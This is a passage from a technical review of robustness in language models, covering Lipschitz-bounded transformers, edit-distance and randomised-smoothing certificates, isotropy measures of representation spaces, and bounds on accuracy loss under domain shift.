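where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. With a = 1 and tokens at 0, 1 and −1, the derivative is 1. With tokens at 0, 10 and −10 it is 67, and with tokens at 0, 100 and −100 it is 6,667. The farther apart the other tokens lie, the faster a nudge to xᵢ shifts the attention towards one end, and nothing limits how far apart they can lie.

The tokens of a real vocabulary lie in a bounded region, where attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant depends on the size of the region. Layer normalisation keeps the inputs to attention bounded by rescaling each vector to a standard size, but its own sensitivity grows without limit as the differences between a vector's coordinates shrink to zero. Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that replaces the product xᵢ·xⱼ with a negative squared distance. This form has a finite Lipschitz constant over the whole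 space, but their bound on that constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens in the input.

### Training under a hard limit

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the Lipschitz constant of transformers below a limit throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, used the weighted-average residual connections, and divided the attention products by the vector size d instead of by √d. Dividing by d gives attention a Lipschitz constant of 1 as long as the root mean square of each input vector is at most 1.

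After each update, they also reduced the norm of any weight matrix that exceeded a set maximum. One way is to divide the matrix by its largest singular value, which shrinks all directions by the same factor. Their own method, the spectral soft cap, shrinks mainly the large singular values. It applies s − αs³ to each singular value s, and then s + αs³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 falls by less than a millionth. The soft cap guarantees the maximum norm only under Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum spectral norm, so the cap can be set just strong enough to cancel the largest possible growth.

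Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million weights on internet text. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

| Maximum weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (tuned baseline) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. Limiting sensitivity had no visible drawback on a much smaller problem, predicting the next character of Shakespeare. A transformer with two million weights and a sensitivity bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

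### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

Most of the exponent comes from attention. With weight norms of 16, the twelve feed-forward blocks contribute a factor of only about 10¹³. The bound for an attention block contains the product of the sizes of its inputs, and the calculation must assume that these sizes grow at every layer by as much as the weights allow.

With a margin of 2, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees that the answer won't change for inputs within about 10⁻²⁶⁴ of the original input. In double-precision arithmetic, the smallest change to a number near 1 is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the certificate covers only the original input.

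The model may still behave smoothly on real text. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, far below the calculated worst case and about a thousandth of the baseline's. But activation size doesn't measure sensitivity, and Newhouse and colleagues report no measurement of how strongly the transformer's outputs respond to changes in its input.

A low bound can be equally uninformative. Dividing all the scores of the 10²⁶⁴ model by 10²⁶³ would lower its bound to 10 and, in exact arithmetic, leave its accuracy at 39.5%. But it would also make all tokens almost equally probable, so the model would be useless for writing text. The 21% result therefore shows only that this training method didn't find a model with a bound of 10, accurate predictions and usable probabilities, not that a bound of 10 rules out accurate predictions.

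Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness only on images. They compared two small classifiers that each labelled 45% of unaltered photographs correctly, one with a sensitivity bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew stronger. The two were also trained with different optimisers, so the lower bound may not fully explain the result.

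Hard limits have generally worked much better for images than for language. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard classifier had a margin of 10.2 on one picture, but a change of size 0.07 was enough to erase it. A classifier with a known Lipschitz constant guaranteed its answer on the same picture for any change up to 0.24. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled such image classifiers to a billion weights, and they were still improving with size. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees that cover comparably large changes.

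A robustness bound can be wrong if power iteration is stopped too early. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so an early estimate understates the Lipschitz constant and overstates the safe distance. Newhouse and colleagues used only two iterations for one of their methods, and the actual norms exceeded the intended maximum by about 10%.

### Certificates that count edits

The Lipschitz inequality compares inputs of equal length, so it doesn't apply when a typo changes the number of tokens. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead uses the Levenshtein distance between the texts themselves, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. For example, "funny" is one edit away from "sunny" and two edits away from both "fnuny" and "unfunny".

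Inside the network, where each character has become a vector, the method uses a related measure, the ERP distance. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them to a total, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its magnitude. The ERP distance is the smallest total that turns one sequence into the other. With this measure, every layer has a Lipschitz constant even when the sequences differ in length. The product of these constants, G, limits how much the margin can change per edit, so an answer with margin m stays the same for up to m/G edits, rounded down. With a margin of 2.7 and G = 1, the guarantee covers two edits.

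The networks in the experiments take single characters as input and have one convolutional layer, which computes each output from a window of five or ten characters. During training, each layer divides its output by its own constant, which keeps G at or below 1. The table gives, for each dataset, the version with the highest verified accuracy at one edit. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the model is guaranteed to label correctly, whatever the edit. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true accuracy under the worst edit, because a search can miss a harmful edit.

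| Dataset | Clean accuracy | One edit: attacked / verified | Two edits: attacked / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items (AG News) | 74.8% | 62.2% / 38.8% | 46.5% / 13.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% / 18.7% | 26.1% / 1.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% / 31.4% | 59.8% / 5.9% |
| Fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% / 91.3% | 79.3% / 75.3% |

The fake-news results come from only 50 articles. For the news items, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible single edit, up to about 86,000 per text, and found that 62.1% of the texts were safe. The certificate therefore missed more than a third of the safe texts, but it took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

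The constraint greatly reduced clean accuracy. On a validation set of short film reviews, unconstrained networks labelled 86% to 89% correctly but had no verified accuracy. With the constraint, clean accuracy fell to 63% to 67%, and verified accuracy rose to 7% to 11%. A classifier that always gave the more common label would score 55.7% on both measures, however many edits were allowed.

Edit distance also sets a limit that better networks can't remove. "The film was funny" and "The film was unfunny" are two character edits apart, so a model that labels both correctly can't have a valid two-edit certificate for either. Covering the typo "fnuny", which is also two edits from "funny", would require such a certificate.

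Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why their method doesn't extend to transformers. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, and transformers do poorly on character-level tasks. The tokeniser would also need its own Lipschitz constant, because editing one character can replace one token with several.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles by treating the model as a black box. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each, and outputs the most common label. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) makes the copies by deleting tokens at random.

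Suppose that the method deletes each token with a probability of 90%, and that 95% of the copies of a long review get the label "positive". Now an attacker replaces one token. In 90% of the copies the replacement is gone, and what remains could equally have come from the original review. The attacker can therefore affect at most 10% of the votes, which leaves "positive" with at least 85%. If p is the original share of votes and the attacker replaces r tokens, the new share p′ satisfies

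p′ ≥ p − (1 − 0.9^r).

After five replacements, "positive" still has at least 54% of the votes. After six, the formula guarantees only 48%, so the prediction is certified for up to five replacements. Similar formulas cover insertions and deletions.

At this deletion rate, about two thirds of the copies of the four-token review "The film was funny" would be empty. Huang and colleagues therefore delete a larger share of longer texts, so that each copy has about the same number of tokens left. On four classification tasks with RoBERTa, this raised the average number of certified edits by more than 50% over earlier voting methods, while clean accuracy fell by at most two points.

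They also report that the typical number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to only about five more edits. RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so in a text of a few hundred tokens, each further edit multiplies the count by several million.

Edits are counted in tokens, so a typo that splits one token into three counts as three edits. The guarantee is also statistical, because Huang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from 4,000 copies and allow a small chance of error. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers substitutes for such certificates that require less computation, including one for inserted tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies large language models by a related method, but its radius covers only word replacements, not insertions or deletions.

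Another way to certify robustness is to add noise to the embeddings and take a vote over the model's predictions, but Huang and colleagues note that the resulting certificates typically don't cover even a single edit. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing a transformer's mistakes, has a similar limitation because its guarantee covers a radius around a representation inside the network, not around the text.

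The share of votes for a label changes gradually as the input changes, but voting doesn't make the model's representations smooth. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a rescaled version of that share has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ for any model. The calculation for the film review also used no property of the model, only the fact that deleting the replaced token makes the copies indistinguishable. The model could place two copies of a review far apart in its representation space and still label both "positive". A single run of the model, without the vote, has no guarantee.

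### What a Lipschitz transformer can represent

A low bound could cost accuracy because no transformer with that bound can represent the right function, or because training fails to find the one that does. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, studied representation. Each layer in their architecture takes a step of gradient descent. An attention layer computes

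x − η·avg(Ay),

where x is the token it is updating, y runs over the tokens in the context, A is a weight matrix, and the average uses attention weights. The derivative with respect to x is I − ηC, where I is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ay. This is the same kind of variance that makes ordinary attention so sensitive, but here the layer subtracts it. If η is at most 2/max‖Ay‖², all the eigenvalues of I − ηC lie between −1 and 1, so the layer can't magnify a change in x.

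Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers of this type can approximate a broad class of functions as closely as one likes. Each function must output a single number, have a constant of 1 with respect to the token being updated, and have a finite constant with respect to the context. The inputs must lie in a bounded region, but the context can be any length. The theorem covers the margin in a two-label task, because that margin is a single number. It doesn't cover a language model's scores for a whole vocabulary, and Furuya and colleagues expect that extension to need new methods.

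The theorem shows that some network of this form approximates the function and satisfies the overall bound, but other networks of the same form may not satisfy the bound. The norms of the first and last linear maps are unlimited. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a model can be trained. It gives no upper limit on the network size required, and the paper includes no training experiments. The permitted η also depends on the range of each layer's inputs, which Furuya and colleagues describe as difficult to estimate precisely.

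### Worst case and average

A hard limit on sensitivity reduces a network's expressive power, partly because of the choice of architecture. Brau and colleagues describe a result that stacks of ReLU layers with limited norms can't represent the absolute value |x| with its full slope. Adding suitable residual connections removes this restriction and lets the network approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

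The rest of the tradeoff is unavoidable, because a correct model must change its answer between nearby texts with different meanings. In the invented embedding table, "funny" and "boring" were 0.9 apart. To label both reviews correctly with a margin of 2, the margin between "positive" and "negative" must change by 4 over that distance, which requires L ≥ 4/(√2·0.9), or about 3.1. The example doesn't establish what L a full language model needs, but such a modest value suggests that much of the gap between 10 and 10²⁶⁴ comes from loose bounds and imperfect training methods rather than the language itself.

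One objection to the whole programme is that the worst case over all possible vectors hardly matters, because people enter real text. This seems right for ordinary users, who are affected by the model's average sensitivity to the typos and paraphrases they actually produce. The product of the layer bounds is almost no guide to that average. But the objection doesn't address attackers, who look for the rare inputs that an average hides. BERT, for example, stayed accurate when words in film reviews were substituted at random, but usually failed under attack.

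## Whether the overall shape of the space matters

A Lipschitz constant limits how far one text's representation can move, but it doesn't constrain how the representations of different texts are arranged. Since about 2019, many researchers have argued that language models arrange representations badly, crowding nearly all of them into a small part of the space. Later experiments with better measures found that crowding does little harm to accuracy on clean text and sometimes improves it. Very few of these experiments tested robustness to typos, attacks or new domains.

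### The narrow cone and how to measure it

In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh compared randomly chosen representations in BERT and GPT-2 and found average cosine similarities approaching 1. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this suggested that the representations fill only a narrow cone. Other researchers argued that the cone hides linguistic information and lowers performance, and they proposed penalties to widen it.

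Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, argue that cosine similarity was the wrong test of isotropy. Isotropy concerns how representations spread around their mean, but average cosine similarity depends mostly on where that mean lies.

| Four points | Average cosine | Variances | IsoScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A square: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | −0.33 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
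| The square moved 10 to the right | 0.99 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1.27 |
| The square stretched tenfold sideways | −0.33 | 50 and 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.36 |

Moving the square raises the average cosine from −0.33 to 0.99 without changing how the points are spread. The average cosine stays at −0.33 if the original square is instead stretched so that one direction has a hundred times the variance of the other.

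IsoScore, which Rudman and others published in 2022, uses the variances instead. For the stretched square, in n = 2 dimensions, the steps are:

1. Rotate the points onto their principal components and take the variance along each, which gives 50 and 0.5.
2. Scale this list to length √n, which gives (1.414, 0.014). Equal variances would give (1, 1).
3. Divide the distance from (1, 1), which is 1.069, by the largest distance possible, √(2(n − √n)) = 1.082. The result is the isotropy defect, δ = 0.988.
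4. Compute φ = (n − δ²(n − √n))²/n² = 0.51, the share of the dimensions that the points fill.
5. Rescale φ so that its lowest possible value becomes 0: (nφ − 1)/(n − 1) = 0.02.

The algebra reduces to a shorter formula. If the λᵢ are the variances, then

IsoScore = (D − 1)/(n − 1), with D = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².

D is the effective dimension, which other papers use as a measure on its own. It equals n when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction holds all the variance. In a 768-dimensional space such as BERT's, an IsoScore of 0.004 means an effective dimension of about 4.

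Effective rank is calculated from a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its main directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ). Written as a matrix with one row per point, the stretched square has singular values of 14.14 and 1.41, so the shares are 0.91 and 0.09 and the effective rank is 1.36. Unlike IsoScore, this calculation doesn't subtract the mean, so moving the unstretched square lowers its effective rank from 2 to 1.27.

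*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on one measure of isotropy. It subtracts the mean from the vectors, averages the cosine distances between them, and finds multilingual models slightly less isotropic than others. Subtracting the mean stops the score from changing when all the vectors shift together, but a square of points still gets the same score after being stretched.

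### Training for more or less isotropy

To find out what isotropy does to accuracy, Rudman and Eickhoff changed it during fine-tuning. Their method, I-STAR, minimises

Loss + λ·(1 − IsoScore*),

so a positive λ rewards isotropy and a negative λ rewards anisotropy. IsoScore* is a version of the score that training can differentiate. A single batch contains too few tokens to estimate hundreds of variances, and the plain score then comes out too low. IsoScore* therefore blends the batch's covariance matrix with one from a sample of 250,000 tokens. Without the blending, accuracy on one inference task fell by up to 6%.

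Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on nine tasks with five random seeds each. They tried three positive and three negative values of λ, and the best value was negative in all 27 combinations of model and task. With that value, I-STAR scored higher than plain fine-tuning in 21 combinations, lower in five and the same in one.

The gains are small. Only three exceeded one point, the largest was 1.2, and one of the losses also exceeded one point. Rudman and Eickhoff chose among 24 settings of λ and the blending weight for each combination, which probably accounts for some of the gains. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because the results favoured a negative λ 27 times out of 27, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

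They also tested CosReg, an older penalty on average cosine similarity, which scored below plain fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 combinations. CosReg moved the mean of the representations, mostly along one coordinate, but BERT's last layer still had an IsoScore* of only 0.004 after training on film reviews. Earlier experiments with this penalty therefore tested the effect of moving the mean and provide little evidence about isotropy.

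All these scores come from unaltered test texts. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning, which leaves few steps to reorganise a space that pretraining has already made anisotropic. Even with a positive λ, the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. A model trained for isotropy from the start might behave differently.

### Clusters need few directions, similarity needs many

Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, offer an explanation for the preference for anisotropy. A linear classifier works best when texts with the same label lie close together and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each text as

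(b − a)/max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to texts with the same label and b is the average distance to those of the nearest other label. They argue that isotropy requires large distances between all texts, including those with the same label, so the two goals are compatible only if no two texts share a label.

This conclusion is too strong. If ten texts sit at each corner of the square in the table and each corner has its own label, the silhouette score and the IsoScore are both 1, the highest possible. The proof does not account for this case because it drops the normalisation that makes IsoScore independent of how large the distances are.

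A counting argument supports a weaker version of this claim. K tight clusters fill at most K − 1 dimensions, so with two labels, perfect clustering means an effective dimension of 1 and an IsoScore of 0. In a space of 768 dimensions, only a task with hundreds of labels could have both tight clusters and high isotropy, but most of the nine I-STAR tasks have two labels.

Mickus and colleagues confirmed the trend by training sets of vectors directly on four classification tasks. During training, the silhouette scores rose and the IsoScores fell, with correlations of −0.81 to −0.98. They deliberately studied only the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on new texts or robustness.

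Other tasks need graded judgements, such as how similar two sentences are or which document best answers a query. Clusters hurt these tasks because similarity jumps at their edges. In 2018 Mu and Viswanath removed the largest principal components from older word vectors, which improved their scores on word similarity. Later researchers reported that isotropy also helps with retrieval and with tasks that span several languages. But Mickus and colleagues point out that most of the favourable evidence relies on faulty measures. They also note that enforcing isotropy has lowered similarity scores in models fine-tuned to judge similarity.

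A single model can produce both kinds of space, depending on the instruction it is given. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) gave the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts to models that adapt their output to an instruction. The average IsoScore of gte-Qwen2 was 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with search-query instructions. Those scores correspond to about 20 and 280 effective dimensions, out of 3,584.

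Classification also still worked well when the vectors were drastically shortened. Using only the first two numbers of each vector, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3, slightly above the 75.7 that a smaller model, E5-large, scored with all 1,024 of its numbers. Retrieval scores fell by about 1.5 points even when 512 numbers were kept. Tsukagoshi and Sasano call this robustness, but they only tested removing numbers from the vectors, not changing the texts.

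### What 108 small models show

The final step uses both the representations and the final matrix, which has one row per token. Earlier studies of the Pythia family of models had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to a loss that worsens late in training. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) tested the link by training 108 new models on 8 to 128 billion tokens. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million weights outside the embeddings. The 18 models of each size differed in batch size (how many texts each update uses), learning rate and its schedule, amount of training text, and weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero.

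Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate small batches and push the rows towards similar directions. The loss, however, was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, and the smallest models did best with weak weight decay, which gave them a very low effective rank. Among models with 28 million weights and a loss near 5, the effective rank ranged from 40% to 80% of its maximum.

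Late worsening didn't require low rank either. Pythia-14M's loss rose near the end of training, just as its effective rank dropped sharply. A near-copy with a different arrangement of attention layers showed neither change. When Kulkarni and colleagues trained that copy on less text with small batches, its rank fell far lower, but its loss did not rise.

The effective rank can change without affecting any prediction. Adding the same vector c to every row of the final matrix adds the same number, h·c, to every token's score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. But the effective rank can fall a long way, as it did when the square moved. Weight decay shrinks any such shared vector, which may be part of why it raises the rank.

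The table gives rank correlations with loss across the 108 models. The first number in each cell is the raw correlation, and the second is the correlation after controlling for the training settings. A dagger marks p < 0.05. "Rounded" is the loss after the weights are quantised. Isotropy here is an older measure, which the mean also affects.

| Loss on | Effective rank | Average cosine | Isotropy |
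|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | −0.70† → −0.13 | 0.60† → −0.17 | −0.24† → −0.28† |
| Program code | −0.67† → −0.13 | 0.58† → −0.23† | −0.18 → −0.16 |
| Training domain, rounded | −0.69† → −0.21† | 0.59† → −0.17 | −0.16 → −0.15 |
| Program code, rounded | −0.66† → −0.22† | 0.56† → −0.19† | −0.06 → −0.07 |

Most of the apparent support for the cone theory disappears with the controls, and what remains is inconsistent. Without the controls, the support looks strong, since models with a higher rank and less aligned rows had lower losses. With them, more isotropic models still had slightly lower losses in the training domain, but on program code, models with more aligned rows had slightly lower losses, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The measures of the last layer's representations had no significant controlled correlation with either loss before rounding.

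The controlled numbers are rough. A second table in the paper gives −0.26 rather than −0.13 for effective rank in the training domain, and a value of −0.26 would probably be significant with 108 models. The controls may also remove too much. If large batches lowered the loss by raising the rank, controlling for batch size would hide a real effect of rank.

The link between rank and loss may also depend on model size. Among the 18 largest models, the controlled correlation was −0.48 and significant, but it wasn't significant at any of the five smaller sizes. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few models. Even the largest are tiny by current standards, though, so the study can't rule out a stronger link at full scale.

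The models' loss in the training domain predicted their loss on the new domain, program code, much better than the geometric measures did. The relationship between the two losses was almost a straight line. Adding a geometric measure to a prediction based on model size, computation and amount of text explained at most 2% more of the variation in loss on code. The shift was also mild, because the models were trained on the Pile, which already contains code.

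Very low rank did hurt models when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded their weights. Models with 4 million parameters and weak weight decay had extremely low rank and low loss before rounding, but much higher loss afterwards. At this size, loss after rounding rose almost steadily as rank fell. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million. This is evidence that geometry matters for robustness to changes in the weights, but the experiment did not change the input text.

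### Effective dimension as a predictor of accuracy

In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about geometry. Across 52 image classifiers, those with a higher effective dimension in the last representation were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.67 after adjusting for model size. Across eight text models fine-tuned on film reviews, those with a higher effective dimension were less accurate, with a stronger correlation of −0.90 after the same adjustment. For example, BERT-tiny had an effective dimension of 4.4 and an accuracy of 83.5%, while ELECTRA-base had 1.3 and 95.3%.

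The number of labels explains much of this. The film reviews have two labels, so perfect clusters would have an effective dimension of 1, and ELECTRA-base comes close. On an inference task with three labels, perfect clusters would have an effective dimension of at most 2, and the best of four models had 1.9. The image classifiers had learned a thousand categories, which take many dimensions to separate well. Effective dimension may therefore predict accuracy largely because it measures how well a model has already separated the labels.

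Yadav also reports a correlation of 0.69, across fifteen text-generating models, between the last layer's effective dimension and "compression", the logarithm of the last layer's effective dimension divided by the first layer's. Neither quantity measures accuracy, and some correlation is unsurprising because compression is calculated from the last layer's effective dimension.

To argue for a causal link between effective dimension and accuracy, Yadav added noise to the last representations of three image classifiers. The effective dimension rose and accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94. But noise can lower accuracy regardless of its effect on the dimension. In one classifier, the effective dimension rose from 10 to 229, yet accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. Another lost 76 points and probably dominates the correlation. Yadav also reduced the dimension by keeping only the largest principal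 components, about 15 in each classifier, and accuracy barely changed. The classifiers therefore didn't need the other directions, but removing those directions didn't make them better.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of 28 models and found that it typically rises, peaks and then falls. In most of the models, the peak came close to the layer at which the model began to favour one answer to a multiple-choice question. This helps locate where a decision forms, but it doesn't show whether the decision survives a change of wording.

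### A bound that joins dimension and sensitivity

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, connect the shape of the space with the Lipschitz constant. Leaving out smaller terms, their bound is

loss on new data ≤ loss on the sample + L·C·n^(−1/d).

Here n is the number of texts in the sample, d is the intrinsic dimension of a layer's representations, and C is a constant. L combines the sensitivity of the remaining layers with that of an ideal predictor that uses the same representations. In the proof, a sample of n representations lies within a Wasserstein distance of roughly n^(−1/d) from the full distribution, and L limits how much this gap can change the average loss.

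With 10,000 texts, the factor n^(−1/d) is 0.16 for d = 5 and 0.63 for d = 20. Halving the factor at d = 20 would take about a million times as many texts, but halving L would have the same effect. On this account, a compact space helps only if the layers after it aren't too sensitive.

The bound assumes a fixed model and a fresh sample from the same distribution. If the loss is also bounded, the elementary Hoeffding's inequality already gives an error of order 1/√n in any dimension, or about 0.01 for 10,000 texts. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a low dimension should help a model generalise, and it doesn't cover distribution shift.

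In a more informative experiment, Yu and colleagues trained small image classifiers and narrowed one layer from 100 units to 10. The intrinsic dimension fell, but the product of the later layers' spectral norms rose, and the gap between training and test performance didn't shrink consistently. That product is a loose upper bound on how sensitive the later layers are to changes in their input, so its rise suggests that compressing a space can make the layers after it more sensitive.

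They also compared twelve language models on an inference task, with accuracies from 60% to 91.5%. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer were more accurate. The models ranged in size from BERT-tiny to DeBERTa-XLarge, but the comparison did not control for size, and it used only clean text.

### Pulling labels apart

Contrastive training shapes the clusters directly. In the supervised form, which *Sentence Embeddings using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes, it pulls texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. The usual penalty for text i and a text p with the same label is

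−ln [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ],

where each z is a representation scaled to length 1, a runs over all the other texts in the batch, and τ is a constant. Suppose "The film was funny" has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one positive review and 0.2 with one negative review, and τ = 0.5. The fraction is 0.77 and the penalty is 0.26. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and −0.5, the penalty falls to 0.06.

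Gunel and colleagues applied this to fine-tuning in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning* (2020). Their models outperformed a strong RoBERTa model when labelled examples were scarce, and were less affected by noise in the training data. Tolerance of noisy training data doesn't imply robustness to typos or attacks at test time, because the contrastive penalty doesn't involve altered texts.

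Another form of contrastive training pulls together the representations of a text and an altered copy of it. This affects smoothness for the chosen alterations as well as structure. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) applies it to word-substitution attacks. It criticises earlier work for testing on ready-made altered texts, which are easier to withstand than an attack that searches for changes that fool the model being tested. *CDAE* (2026) uses contrastive training to keep sentence representations stable under changes that preserve the meaning, and describes such changes as neglected compared with deliberate attacks.

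### Which studies tested robustness

Most of the evidence on the shape of the space concerns clean performance.

| Study | Clean performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Rudman and Eickhoff | Nine language tasks | Not tested |
| Mickus and colleagues | Clustering of training data only | Not tested |
| Tsukagoshi and Sasano | Classification, clustering, retrieval, similarity | Only to shortened vectors |
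| Kulkarni and colleagues | Loss in the training domain | Loss on program code, rounded weights |
| Yadav | Images and text | Noise inside image classifiers |
| Yu and colleagues | Images and text | Not tested |
| Gunel and colleagues | Language tasks with few examples | Noisy training data |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Eight language datasets | Attacks on the text |

SemRoDe provides the clearest sign that structure can matter under attack. It aligned the representations of clean texts, as a group, with those of attacked texts, which made BERT much harder to fool. Because the training used attacked texts, this result doesn't show that isotropy or tight clusters would help by themselves.

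The direct claim for isotropy comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. Their method, PURE, takes the matrix X of a text's token representations at the last layer, finds its strongest direction v₁ and removes it:

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

Fine-tuning then proceeds as usual. They expect a more uniform space to have fewer places where a small change crosses the boundary between labels. Across the eight datasets, they report better resistance to attacks and about the same clean accuracy. Removing more than one direction made clean accuracy fall sharply.

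It isn't clear that isotropy produced the gain. The formula doesn't subtract the mean, so the strongest direction, v₁, may point towards it. For the square that moved to the right, v₁ is the direction of the mean, and removing it leaves all four points on a line, which lowers the IsoScore from 1 to 0. But losing one direction matters far less in hundreds of dimensions, and removing a truly dominant direction does make the space more isotropic. PURE also changes how the model combines tokens into one vector, and it finds v₁ with a randomised algorithm. Randomness can disrupt an attack's search without making the model's answers more stable.

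The results for PURE and I-STAR are compatible. PURE changes how tokens are spread within a single text and was tested under attack, while I-STAR changes how they are spread across many texts and was tested only on clean text. Attacking calibrated I-STAR models trained with positive and negative λ would test more directly whether isotropy itself improves robustness.

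## Whether smoothness helps when the domain changes

Smoothness can help in a new domain only through the overall distance between the training domain and the new one, because a text from the new domain is not an altered copy of another text. In theory, that distance limits how much worse the model can get. In experiments, smoothing has mostly raised or lowered accuracy in new domains by a point or two.

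### A limit on the rise in loss

Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as one minus the probability of the correct label, and suppose that it has Lipschitz constant L as a function of the input. Pair every text x from the old domain P with a text x′ from the new domain Q. Within each pair the loss rises by at most L‖x′ − x‖, so on average it rises by at most L times the average distance between partners. This holds for every way of pairing the texts, and the average distance in the best pairing is the Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q). Therefore

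risk in Q ≤ risk in P + L·W₁(P, Q),

where the risk is the average loss. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.2, the risk can rise by at most 0.1. With a distance of 4, the bound allows a rise of 2, which is no limit at all on a loss that can't exceed 1.

The bound assumes the same labelling rule in both domains and the same label for neighbouring texts. A weaker version does without these assumptions. Hold the label fixed when measuring L, pair labelled texts, and count the pairs whose labels differ:

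risk in Q ≤ risk in P + L·(average distance) + (share of pairs with different labels).

If 15% of the pairs in the first example disagree, the risk can rise by 0.25 instead of 0.1. "The film was funny" and "The milk tasted funny" would be one such pair. Smoothing can lower L, but it doesn't change the share of pairs that disagree.

Labels can differ even when the text is identical. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, 2023) train models to mark names in Wikipedia sentences and sort them into eight types, such as persons and organisations, then test them on legal documents where every legal entity is labelled "miscellaneous". A court that counts as an organisation under the Wikipedia labels would be miscellaneous under the legal ones, even though the distance between the identical texts is zero.

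The bound is also weak for any model that classifies words correctly. In the invented embedding table, "funny" and "boring" were 0.9 apart. If a model gives "funny" a 95% probability of being positive and "boring" a 5% probability, its loss changes by 0.9 over that distance, so L is at least 1. If the model's risk in the old domain is 0.05, the bound reaches 1 by a distance of 0.95 and no longer guarantees anything. Changing "funny" to "boring" covers almost that distance, and two domains of whole reviews are likely to be much farther apart.

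### Harder texts or a weaker model

Most studies measure robustness to a new domain by the source drop, which is the model's score in its training domain minus its score in the new one. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* that this can be misleading without a second measure, the target drop, which compares the model with one trained on texts from the new domain.

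In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 in each of two other domains, B and C. The source drop is 15 in both cases. But a model trained on B scores 80 in B, while a model trained on C scores only 70 in C. The target drop is therefore 5 for B and −5 for C. Domain C is simply hard, and the model from A copes with it better than one trained for it. (Plain Llama's transfer from QNLI to RTE, in the JacHess experiments, is a real case, with a target drop of about −5.)

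The two measures differ by a term that has nothing to do with transfer:

source drop = target drop + (A's score at home − the new domain's score at home).

A hard target domain therefore makes any model look fragile, and an easy one can hide fragility. For example, a model trained on domain C may score higher on domain A than on C, but still lower on A than a model trained there.

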